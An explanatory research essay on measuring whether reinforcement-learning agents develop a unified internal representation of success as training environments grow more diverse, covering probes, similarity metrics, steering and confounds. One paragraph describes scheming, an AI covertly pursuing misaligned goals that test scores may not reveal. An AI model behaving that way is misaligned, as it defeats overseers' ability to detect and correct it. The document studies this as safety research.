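# Whether success representations become more unified as reinforcement-learning environment diversity grows

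## What does it mean for an agent to represent success, and for that representation to be unified?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. An agent trained in several settings may develop an internal signal that tracks whether the current attempt is going well. This signal may be the same in every setting or different in each. Whether training in more, and more varied, settings pushes agents towards a single signal is an open question. Nobody seems to have varied the number of settings and measured the signal directly, so most of the evidence is indirect.

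### An agent with three jobs

A language model might train in three environments, meaning settings that each have their own rules, observations and reward (here, points). In the first, it walks through a text maze by typing a compass direction at each turn, and earns a point for reaching the exit. In the second, it repairs a broken program and earns a point if the program's tests pass. In the third, it shops on a simulated website and earns a point for putting the right item in the basket. This mix is fairly realistic. The experiments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used five environments, including a web shop and a grid world. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give two typical examples, a code repository with failing tests and a clone of the Airbnb website.

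During training, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the network computes) to make successful strategies more likely. The grader can be a set of tests or another language model with a marking scheme. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and compare early ones with late ones to see what the training changed.

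One more idea from the theory matters here, the value function. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, define it as the expected discounted future reward for a policy from a given state. In symbols,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the current state, $r_1$ the reward at the next step, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Say $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the exit pays one point. An agent certain to walk straight to the exit has a value of about 0.90 when it stands three moves away and about 0.63 when it stands ten moves away. An agent on the very same square whose policy is to walk in circles forever has a value of zero.

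Some training methods include a separate component that estimates this quantity. GRPO, a common method for language models, instead compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. This does not require the network to estimate how well it is doing. If the network contains such an estimate anyway, either training produced it as a by-product or the language model already had it before reinforcement learning began.

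The place to look for it is the activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. A success representation is a pattern in the activations that tracks whether the current attempt is succeeding or will succeed. The simplest kind is a success direction. To find one, a researcher averages the activations over successful attempts, averages them over failed ones, and subtracts:

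$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{success}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{failure})$$

Here $h$ is one such list of numbers, and how far a new $h$ lies along $v$ is used as a measure of success. A slightly more general tool is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from activations. In steering, the researcher instead adds $v$ to the activations and checks whether behaviour changes.

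Such a representation, when found after reinforcement learning, may not have come from that training. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) examines robot-control models trained only to imitate recorded actions, without reward. Simple probes could predict future success from these models' activations. Given pairs of moments from the same task and timestep, probes on one of the models ranked about 92% of the pairs correctly.

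### From separate codes to a shared one

Suppose the three-job agent does have success representations. At one extreme, they are unrelated, and "exit near", "tests pass" and "right item in basket" each shift the agent's activations along a different direction. Finding the maze direction would then not help a researcher find the shopping one. At the other extreme, the representations are fully unified, and all three events shift the activations along the same direction.

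Even a fully unified agent needs different computations to recognise that a maze's exit is near and to interpret a test log. But it represents the results of both in the same place, and shares any downstream mechanisms that use them. One mechanism for deciding whether to continue or turn back could then serve the maze, the code and the shop.

Most real networks probably sit somewhere in between. Each environment's direction might be the sum of a common part and a private part, so that $v_{\text{maze}} = s + u_{\text{maze}}$ and $v_{\text{code}} = s + u_{\text{code}}$. If these parts are all perpendicular and equally long, the maze and coding directions are 60 degrees apart, so they are related but distinct. Or the environments might fall into clusters. The maze and the shop both involve moving through a series of places to reach a target, so they could share a representation of success while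 programming has a separate one. A single unification score can miss this structure, because an agent with two tight, unrelated clusters could have the same average similarity as an agent with a weak common part across all environments.

The best worked-out case of this kind concerns truth, not success. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, internally represents statements as true or false. It covered five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two more unusual kinds of lying: telling users what they already believe, and lying in a setup where the user expects falsehoods. After removing the directions that worked across all domains, the researchers could still find directions that worked in one domain and dropped towards chance in the others. With a different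 erasure test, they found directions that worked in some groups of domains but not elsewhere. The network therefore had general, partly shared and domain-specific codes. Success might be organised differently, but asking whether a network has one code or many seems too blunt.

### Unification, convergence and general probes

Unification is the degree to which a single model's success representations are similar across environments. The question about diversity is how that similarity changes from a model trained in three environments to one trained in thirty or three hundred.

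A much larger literature studies a similar-sounding topic, convergence between models, by showing the same inputs to separately trained networks and comparing the results. Its best-known claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge towards a common representation as they become more capable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) review the current dispute in *From Plato to Aristotle*. After correcting the evidence for similarity expected by chance, critics found that larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours. However, the trend largely disappeared in centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Shi and colleagues show that the correction itself can cause this disappearance, and they consider convergence of the whole arrangement still an open question.

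Whether separately trained networks converge doesn't settle whether each one's representation of success is unified. Two copies of the three-job agent, trained separately, could learn the same three unrelated success codes, which would be convergence without unification. Each copy could also learn a single success code for all three jobs while the two networks arranged everything else differently.

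A single probe that predicts success in every environment is easily mistaken for evidence that the agent's representation is unified. Suppose a fully fragmented agent has three perpendicular success directions, one each for the maze, code and shop environments. A probe fitted on data from all three, with the agent's weights unchanged, can learn the sum $v_{\text{maze}} + v_{\text{code}} + v_{\text{shop}}$. This sum tracks success in each environment, provided that activity along the other two directions stays low there.

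Something similar may be happening in the truth experiments. Probes that Ying and colleagues fitted on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored around 0.55 on the two odder kinds of lying, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single probe fitted on all of these kinds did well on all of them, with no change to the model. They take this to confirm that domain-general truth directions exist, which is right if a truth direction is any direction from which truth can be read. It is weaker evidence that the network uses such a direction. Steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse, whereas steering along the domain-specific ones raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. They acknowledge that the general directions may not causally affect how truthful the outputs are.

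The same work also compares two versions of the 70-billion-parameter network. In the version trained only to predict text, probes fitted on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on lies told to please the user. In the version further trained as a chat assistant, the same method scored 0.62. This comparison changes the network while keeping the probing method fixed, as the diversity question requires. The representation became less shared after chat training, so further training does not automatically unify representations.

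### How many environments, and how different

"More diverse training" can mean training in more environments or in more varied ones, and it is easy to increase one with little or no change in the other. Adding a hundred new mazes to the three-job agent's training greatly increases the number of environments but barely changes their variety. If an agent trains in two mazes, replacing one with a web shop makes its environments much more varied without changing their number.

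Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, offer a tidy way of drawing the lines. They treat an environment as a set of executable rules covering the available actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal pursued under those rules, with its own constraints, starting conditions and test of success. Sending the shopper after a kettle when yesterday it was a lamp creates a new task. Rebuilding the website so that it accepts different commands creates a new environment. They also propose a distance between two environments $E$ and $E'$:

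$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\, P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

To compute this distance, we run each policy in a set $\Pi$ for $H$ steps in both environments, record everything the agent sees, does and gets back (the $z$'s), and take the largest difference between the two records, as measured by $D$, that any policy produces. A distance of zero means that the environments are indistinguishable under those policies, even if their underlying code differs. The distance depends heavily on the choice of $D$. If $D$ only registers whether two records are distinguishable, moving one wall in a maze can count as much as replacing the maze with a shop. A useful measure of variety would have to assign these two changes very different distances.

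Levels of one game, for example, share controls, physics and scoring but differ in layout, so they are narrow variants of one environment. An agent that trains on a thousand mazes can use a single code for "exit near" in all of them, because success looks much the same in each. That code would transfer well from level to level while representing nothing more abstract than being near the exit.

Published counts of environments can mislead for the same reason. Barber and Denain note that the industry has no clear boundary between an environment and a task: one spreadsheet clone may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly contains just one. A thousand coding environments could be a thousand repositories with the same tools and similar tests. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines diversity as broad and non-redundant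 coverage, and warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns when their environments are too alike. By that definition, most of those repositories might add very little diversity.

### Expecting success, recognising it, wanting it

Success representations can also differ in whether they represent expected success or achieved success. The maze agent may represent expected success when it is two moves from the exit with a clear path, and achieved success when it is on the exit square and has been awarded the point. A value function captures only expected success. Once the maze is over, there is no reward left to expect, so the value drops to zero just when a signal for achieved success should peak.

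*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's recognition of an outcome from its earlier expectation of it, and finds that much of what looked like recognition was leftover expectation. In its text maze, an unavoidable wind carries the agent onto a tile worth either plus or minus fifteen points. In half the runs, a message announces the landing tile three steps ahead; the matching runs have no warning. Afterwards, both versions of the agent get the same statement of how the score changed. If a good-versus-bad direction registered only the outcome, the warning should make no difference to it. But a direction fitted on the announced runs kept only 24% to 55% of its above-chance accuracy on the unannounced ones, depending on the model. It kept at least 87% when the score statement was changed from a number to a sentence. In replayed transcripts of one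 small model, swapping a good announcement for a bad one reversed the direction's reading after the event, while swapping the report of where the agent landed hardly changed it.

These were small models in a single maze, but the result matters for measuring unification. Someone who compares an expectation signal from the maze with a recognition signal from the shop could mistake a difference in timing for evidence that the agent has separate codes.

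Wanting success is also different from predicting or noticing it, since an agent can do either without that representation driving its behaviour. Jiang and colleagues found a direction in the language model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to achieve its goal. Training the model to prefer a particular word raised the reading along this direction after the model had used that word. But when they artificially raised the reading on one of the options in the user's message, the model did not pick that option more often. They interpret the direction as confidence in the model's own course rather than the desirability of the word. A direction can also influence behaviour without being what ordinarily drives it. Steering along Li and colleagues' maze direction changed 3.8% of actions, but a bad announcement changed about 41%, and deleting the direction at the layer they had chosen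 left the gap between the agent's responses to good and bad announcements almost unchanged.

Philosophers make the same distinction for people. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) separates a desire from the belief that it is satisfied, and both from pleasure. Someone with an addiction may badly want something, get it, know they have it, and barely enjoy it. These need not occur together in a neural network either, and none of the experiments above depends on the network feeling anything.

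AI safety researchers are interested in this question mostly because it bears on what an agent wants. We would expect an agent with a general goal, one it pursues in mazes, coding tasks and shopping tasks alike, to represent success in the same way in each. General goals also figure in accounts of how training could produce a scheming AI. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, defines scheming as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals", and test scores may not reveal it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes schemers as one of several types of AI that training could favour equally. Another is the "kludge", a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the same high-scoring behaviour. If the two types behave identically, researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart, though a shared representation of success would not be enough to show that an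 agent has a general goal.

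## How can the degree of unification be measured?

Suppose a researcher has recorded the three-job agent's activations during many successful and failed runs in the maze, the code repository and the shop. The researcher would naturally start by fitting a separate success direction for each environment, because a probe fitted on all three at once can do well even if the agent's success representations are fully fragmented. The researcher then has to compare the directions, and the usual methods can give very different results.

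### The angle between two directions

The simplest comparison is the cosine of the angle between the directions from environments $A$ and $B$:

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\|v_A\|\,\|v_B\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Neuroscientists average such cosines into a "parallelism score", which measures how similarly a brain region or network represents a variable in different contexts. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) computed this score for the rules of a puzzle. They subtracted activations between pairs of contexts that differed in only one rule, then averaged the cosines between the resulting vectors. To estimate the score expected by chance, they shuffled the labels a thousand times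 and recomputed the score each time.

The size of the cosine that two random directions have by chance depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.3 70B, it is typically within about 0.01 of zero. But activations fill only a small part of that space. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their truth data below 100, and in 100 dimensions random cosines of 0.1 are common.

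Estimation error, by contrast, makes directions look more different than they are. Splitting one environment's runs in half and fitting a direction to each half shows how large this effect is. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, a fully unified agent would also show about 0.6 between the maze and the shop, given the same amount of data.

### Does a maze probe work in the shop?

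Cross-environment transfer tests whether a direction that predicts success in one environment also predicts it in another. The researcher fits a probe in the maze, applies it in the shop without refitting, and measures its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the shop runs backwards, so the two environments' codes for success are related but reversed.

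AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so transfer can be perfect even if every shop run scores higher than every maze run. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) pairs a classifier test of this kind with a stricter one, in which a regression fitted on one half of the possible inputs must predict actual values on the other half. For a value function, the stricter test checks whether the activation pattern for "70% likely to succeed" in the maze also means 70% in the shop.

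High transfer does not require similar directions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a standard result to show why. Let $w$ be the maze probe, $\delta$ the difference between the average successful and average failed activations in the shop, and $\Sigma_0$ the covariance of the activations within each of those two groups. If the probe's scores are normally distributed in each group,

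$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{w^{\top}\delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_0\, w}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. Say the noise is equal in all directions and the shop's successes and failures lie ten standard deviations apart. A maze direction with a cosine of just 0.3 to the shop's direction still has an SNR of 3, and its AUROC is 0.98. If the successes and failures were only two standard deviations apart, the same maze direction would score 0.66. So transfer depends on how cleanly the new environment separates success from failure as well as on how much code the two environments share.

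Transfer can also be low when the success directions share a common part. Suppose the maze direction is $s + u_{\text{maze}}$, where $s$ is shared with the shop, $u_{\text{maze}}$ is private to the maze, and the two have equal length. In the shop, success shifts the activations by two standard deviations along $s$, but activity along $u_{\text{maze}}$ fluctuates five times as much as activity along $s$, for reasons unrelated to success. A probe using only $s$ would score 0.92 in the shop, while the maze probe, which also includes $u_{\text{maze}}$, scores 0.61.

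A refinement of the cosine takes some of this into account. Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it in the test environment, whose covariance is $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A^{\top}\Sigma\, v_B}{\sqrt{v_A^{\top}\Sigma\, v_A}\,\sqrt{v_B^{\top}\Sigma\, v_B}}$$

In Ying and colleagues' truth experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Earlier, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reported only a moderate correlation of 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct.

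However, the weighted cosine is not independent evidence of unification. The theory that explains its success shows that it and AUROC both depend on the same signal-to-noise ratio, so reporting both more or less measures transfer twice. The relationship is also looser for directions found by subtracting averages, which include most success directions. For these, the weighted cosine explained 79% of the variation.

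A transfer score also needs a chance baseline. *STONIC* (2026), which profiles the values of language models, used a permutation baseline to judge how well its probes transferred between question banks. One of its three targets transferred worse than that baseline. Even where probes transferred well between related models, the paper calls the result "predictive compatibility", not causal alignment.

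### How many directions are there?

With more than two environments, it helps to summarise the whole set of directions by its effective dimensionality. A common measure is the participation ratio. Put the cosines between $K$ unit-length success directions in a $K \times K$ matrix, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, and compute

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

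If all the directions coincide, one eigenvalue is $K$ and the others are zero, so the ratio is 1. If the directions are all perpendicular to each other, every eigenvalue is 1, so the ratio is $K$.

When every pair has the same cosine $c$, the answer has a simple form. The matrix has ones on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. Each row sums to $1 + (K-1)c$, so the vector of all ones is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. Any vector whose entries sum to zero is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue $1 - c$, and there are $K - 1$ independent vectors of this kind. The eigenvalues therefore add up to $K$, and their squares add up to

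$$\left(1 + (K-1)c\right)^2 + (K-1)(1-c)^2 = K\left(1 + (K-1)c^2\right)$$

Dividing $K^2$ by this gives

$$\text{PR} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)c^2}$$

Here are some values for an agent with four environments:

| Arrangement of the four directions | Average cosine | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 0 | 4 |
| Every pair at 1/3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two pairs, identical within a pair and perpendicular between pairs | 0.33 | 2 |
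| Every pair at 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.29 |
| Every pair at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 |

The participation ratio can distinguish an agent whose success directions share a weak common part across all environments from one whose directions form two tight clusters, which the average cosine cannot do. However, different arrangements can have the same ratio. Two tight clusters and four directions with every pairwise cosine at 0.58 can both give a ratio of 2, so it helps to report the full cosine matrix too. Because the formula squares the cosines, it counts two exactly opposite success directions as one. Estimation error can also raise the ratio. If it reduces true cosines of 1 to 0.6, four identical directions will have a ratio of 1.92 instead of 1.

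The participation ratio is especially misleading when comparing agents trained on different numbers of environments. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, the ratio is 2 for three environments, 3.64 for thirty and 3.96 for three hundred, so an agent trained on more environments would appear less unified even though its codes were just as similar. Agents with different training sets therefore need to be tested on the same set of environments.

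### Why CKA is a poor fit

CKA, the score behind much of the debate about convergence between models, compares whole layers. A researcher runs the same inputs through two networks and records each layer's activations in a matrix, $X$ or $Y$, with one row per input. After centring the columns,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each network in effect yields a table of how similar every pair of inputs is. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine between the two tables.

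Centered kernel alignment (CKA) requires each row of one set of activations to correspond to a row of the other. Shop pages don't correspond to maze squares, so CKA can't directly compare one agent's representations of the two. It can compare two agents on the same mixture of maze, coding and shopping runs, but success would barely affect the score because CKA gives more weight to high-variance components. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) shows that CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances, so a component with ten times the variance in both networks counts a hundred times as much.

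For example, take a fully unified agent and a fully fragmented one, and show both the same balanced set of successes and failures from three environments. Suppose they tell the environments apart in the same way, these differences account for ten times as much variance as success, and nothing else varies. The environment differences form two components with a variance of 5 each, which contribute $25 + 25 = 50$ to the sums in the formula. Success contributes 1 for the unified agent and 1/3 for the fragmented one, whose success variance is split over three directions. CKA works out at

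$$\sqrt{\frac{50 + 1/3}{50 + 1}} \approx 0.993$$

So the two agents look almost identical under CKA, although they are at opposite extremes of unification. If they had initially distinguished the environments in different ways and further training had made those distinctions similar, CKA would have risen towards 0.99 without any change in either success code. The assumption about variance is realistic, because activations in the experiments of Azizian and colleagues clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

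Experiments with real networks show the same weakness. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA was sensitive only to changes in the ten largest components of a representation. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), CKA stayed high after deletions had cut a model's accuracy by over 15 percent. In *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, Yellapragada (2020) constructed networks with opposing outputs whose features were very similar by CKA.

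A whole-layer similarity score needs a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a network's width and depth distort raw scores, and sets the zero point by shuffling how inputs are paired. In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) used a different similarity score on navigation agents. They compared pairs trained on different tasks with pairs trained on the same task from different random starts. The same-task pairs show how much difference to expect from chance alone.

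### Steering with a borrowed direction

None of these measures can show that the agent uses the direction. For that, the researcher can take the success direction from the maze and add it to the activations while the agent is shopping:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{maze}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The outcome should be a behaviour that exists in both environments, such as how often the agent abandons its current approach. If $\Delta_{\text{shop}}(v)$ is the change in that behaviour in the shop when the researcher adds $v$, a natural score is

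$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{shop}}(v_{\text{maze}})}{\Delta_{\text{shop}}(v_{\text{shop}})}$$

with both directions scaled to the same length. A score near 1 means that the borrowed direction works as well as the shop's own. The ratio is meaningless if the shop's own direction has almost no effect, which is a real risk given how weakly some known success directions steer.

A strong push in any direction can disrupt a network, so steering experiments need a control that uses random directions of the same length. Even with this control, steering alone is not enough to measure unification, because a direction for general persistence or boldness could alter behaviour in every environment without tracking success in any of them.

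A failed steering attempt is also ambiguous, because the direction may be contaminated with other information that affects the result. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction may have steered badly because the network doesn't use it. But they suspect that it had absorbed part of the representation of lying to please the user, which was irrelevant to the factual questions in the test. Steering with the direction specific to that kind of lying did even more damage.

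### Telling a hard task from a failing run

All of these measures assume that the fitted direction tracks success, but it may instead track how hard the task looks. Some tasks are much harder than others, so a probe can separate successful from failed runs without any information about how the attempt is going.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the run itself and scores each run by its task's failure rate. There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten failures with one of the ten successes. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both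 runs come from the same task and tie, and in one the order is wrong. The AUROC is therefore $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$. Within either task, all runs get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

They separate the two kinds of information by splitting the pairs:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, A_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\, A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same model attempting the same task. $A_{\text{within}}$ is an average of the AUROCs on single tasks, in which tasks with more such pairs weigh more. If task $u$ has $n_u$ pairs and an AUROC of $A_u$, and there are $N$ same-task pairs in all,

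$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u n_u\, A_u$$

Only tasks with both successful and failed runs count. In the benchmarks examined, $\lambda$ was below 0.0007, so pooled AUROC includes almost no comparisons between runs of the same task. On one large set of coding runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, while published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94.

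Their experiment with hidden states is the most relevant part for success representations. Two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. The researchers replayed the recorded runs up to the first, third, fifth or tenth turn, took last-token activations from four layers, fitted linear probes, and tested them on held-out tasks. Average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. No combination of layer and turn gave a statistically significant result for Laguna, and only one did for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.551.

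The controls make it unlikely that the method is at fault. When the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome, the same procedure found it with an AUROC of 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels stayed near chance. Probes on the activations could also recover the run's length almost perfectly and identify the agent's code repository. On Laguna's runs, three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at every turn tested, but they scored 0.502 to 0.503 within task, which is close to chance.

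Agents may still have a success representation despite this result. With 142 usable tasks for Laguna, the study could rule out a within-task AUROC above roughly 0.55, but not one of 0.53. It also probed only the first ten turns, when the outcome of an attempt may not yet be settled. Predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour were also near chance at these early points, but reached 0.656 on complete runs. A success direction for coding agents should probably come from later in the run.

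The same thing happens when language models solve mathematics problems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) rebuilt a published probe that seemed to predict from the first four tokens whether an answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496, close to chance, within problems.

This confound could easily produce a false finding of unification. A language model may well have one code for "this request looks hard" that works for mazes, repairs and shopping. Probes that picked up this code would transfer well between environments, even if the agent had no shared code for how the current attempt was going. However, a real value function should include difficulty, because an agent's expected reward before its first move depends on how hard the task is for it. The within-task comparison removes this part of value by design and keeps the part that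 changes during the run.

Building the success direction from runs of the same task avoids this problem. For each task with both outcomes, the difference is the average successful activation minus the average failed one at the same turn, and the direction is the average of these differences over tasks. GRPO already generates several attempts at each task during training, so this may require no extra data. With only one attempt per task, a weaker check is whether the probe beats one fitted to activations from before the agent acts. *No Answer Needed* (2025) fits probes of this kind, which predict a model's accuracy from the question alone.

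### Length, format and confident wording

Run length can still confound comparisons between runs of the same task. Failed runs may be longer because the agent goes in circles, or shorter because it gives up. In Bulut's search for a real within-problem signal, most of it came from three of 22 problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The remedy is to compare runs at the same turn, match them for length where possible, and report how well length alone predicts success. A checkpoint a quarter of the way through each run is not a fair one, because its position depends on when the run will end. One failure predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt scored 0.630 at that point but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of the run visible. Short runs have already ended by the later checkpoints, so the researcher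 should follow a fixed set of runs that all last long enough to reach them.

Output format can bias the result in either direction. If every grader prints the word "passed", the directions may agree because they all track that word. If the maze's output is prose and the shop's is structured data, the difference in format may hide a shared success code. Researchers can vary the format independently of the outcome, take activations at a token that is the same in successful and failed runs, and compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a convincing margin between probes and text-only classifiers. Its probes predicted which capabilities a request calls for, and on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording they were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers.

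Confident wording is harder to deal with, because agents often write things like "great, that worked" when they succeed, so a probe could be tracking tone instead of success. The best test uses runs in which a confident agent fails and a gloomy one succeeds, or transcripts edited so that only the tone changes. Ying and colleagues did something similar for truth by asking a model to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected ones. A probe fitted on that data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. It had evidently learned something closer to "what the user expects" than to truth, so it ranked true and false statements backwards when the true statements were the expected ones.

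Any probe needs two more controls. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred runs, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so researchers also fit it to arbitrary labels and report how much better it does on the real ones, which is called selectivity. They should also run the probe on the model before training. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches language-model agents to keep track of a hidden counter. After training, probes decoded the counter well above chance and with good selectivity, but they did about as well on the model before training. Without that comparison, the result could have been mistaken for an effect of the reward.

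### When the word "unified" is justified

There is no agreed threshold for unification, but a fairly small set of results would be convincing. For each environment in a fixed panel, the researcher fits a success direction separately, using runs of the same task at a comparable stage. Each direction should rank successful runs above failed runs of the same task in the other environments. It should do so nearly as well as the directions fitted in those environments, and better than length or text alone. These results would establish that the directions track success and that the information carries over between environments.

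Directions that are far apart can still transfer, so measuring unification also requires the full matrix of cosines between directions. In a unified representation, these cosines should be about as high as those between directions from two halves of one environment's data, which would bring the participation ratio close to its noise-limited minimum. If transfer is good but the cosines are well below that level, the representations are better described as "overlapping" than "unified".

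The causal test is to steer the agent in each environment with success directions found in the others. If the representation is unified, these directions should change the agent's behaviour in the same way as the direction found locally, and about as much, while random directions of equal length should have little effect. If an agent passes the transfer and cosine-similarity tests but fails this one, an observer can read success from a shared signal, but we don't yet have evidence that the agent relies on it.

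## Why might more tasks produce a shared representation, and does it happen in small networks?

The main argument for expecting unification is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possible solutions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call this the multitask scaling hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They credit an earlier version to Cao and Yamins, whose contravariance principle is that harder goals have fewer solutions.

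Their own evidence comes from 78 vision models. The models that did well on more benchmark tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did. This is a correlation, and it concerns convergence between models, so it is weak evidence about whether any one model reuses an internal representation across tasks.

The hypothesis's claim that fewer networks can solve more tasks is close to true by definition, because any network that solves ten tasks also solves the first three. But the networks that remain don't have to be unified. The three-job agent can do its jobs with three unrelated success codes, and it can take on a fourth job if it has room for a fourth code. Something else has to favour sharing. Huh and colleagues suggest a simplicity bias, in which deep networks tend towards simple fits to their data, and bigger networks more so. If one success code is simpler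 than four, training should tend to find it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute between one and six logic gates at once. For each trained network, they counted the explanations that fitted it perfectly, where an explanation is a logical circuit plus a claim about which neurons implement it. The count fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no significant change. For a single gate, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000 under one search method, and from 8 to 3,700 under another.

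These are explanations of one trained network, not a count of the networks that could do the job. Still, at least at this tiny scale, adding size to the network seems to loosen the constraints much faster than adding tasks tightens them. We should therefore be cautious about expecting a few dozen environments to leave a large language model with only one possible solution.

### Yes-or-no questions about five hidden variables

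Johnston and Fusi explain why training might produce a shared representation even when alternatives exist. Their running example is berries, which vary in colour and shape. In the experiments, each stimulus has $D$ hidden variables of this kind, usually five, and a first network thoroughly scrambles them into the activity of 500 units. This activity has an effective dimensionality of about 190, and a probe fitted on half the range of hidden values does badly on the other half.

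A second network receives the scrambled activity and makes $P$ binary classifications of each stimulus. For each classification, a random flat boundary divides the five-dimensional space of hidden variables, and the network has to output which side the stimulus is on. The network could do this well without unscrambling anything, because a linear readout of the scrambled input already does.

To see why it unscrambles the input anyway, take a simplified version with a linear output. Let $x$ be the hidden variables, $A$ a $P \times D$ matrix whose rows define the boundaries, $r$ the activations in the last layer before the output, and $W$ the output weights. The error on one stimulus is

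$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\text{sign}(Ax) - W r\right\|^2$$

and a step of gradient descent, if it could act on the activations directly, would change them to

$$r + \mu\, W^{\top}\big(\text{sign}(Ax) - W r\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the step size. Every step mixes some of the correct answers into the activations. Over training, $r$ therefore comes to look like a linear transformation of the answers, $\text{sign}(Ax)$, and its main component has as many dimensions as the answers do.

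There are $P$ answers, but they are correlated, because all the boundaries cut through the same five-dimensional space. If the boundary vectors have length 1, the correlation between the answers to questions $i$ and $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(A_i \cdot A_j) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\, A_i \cdot A_j$$

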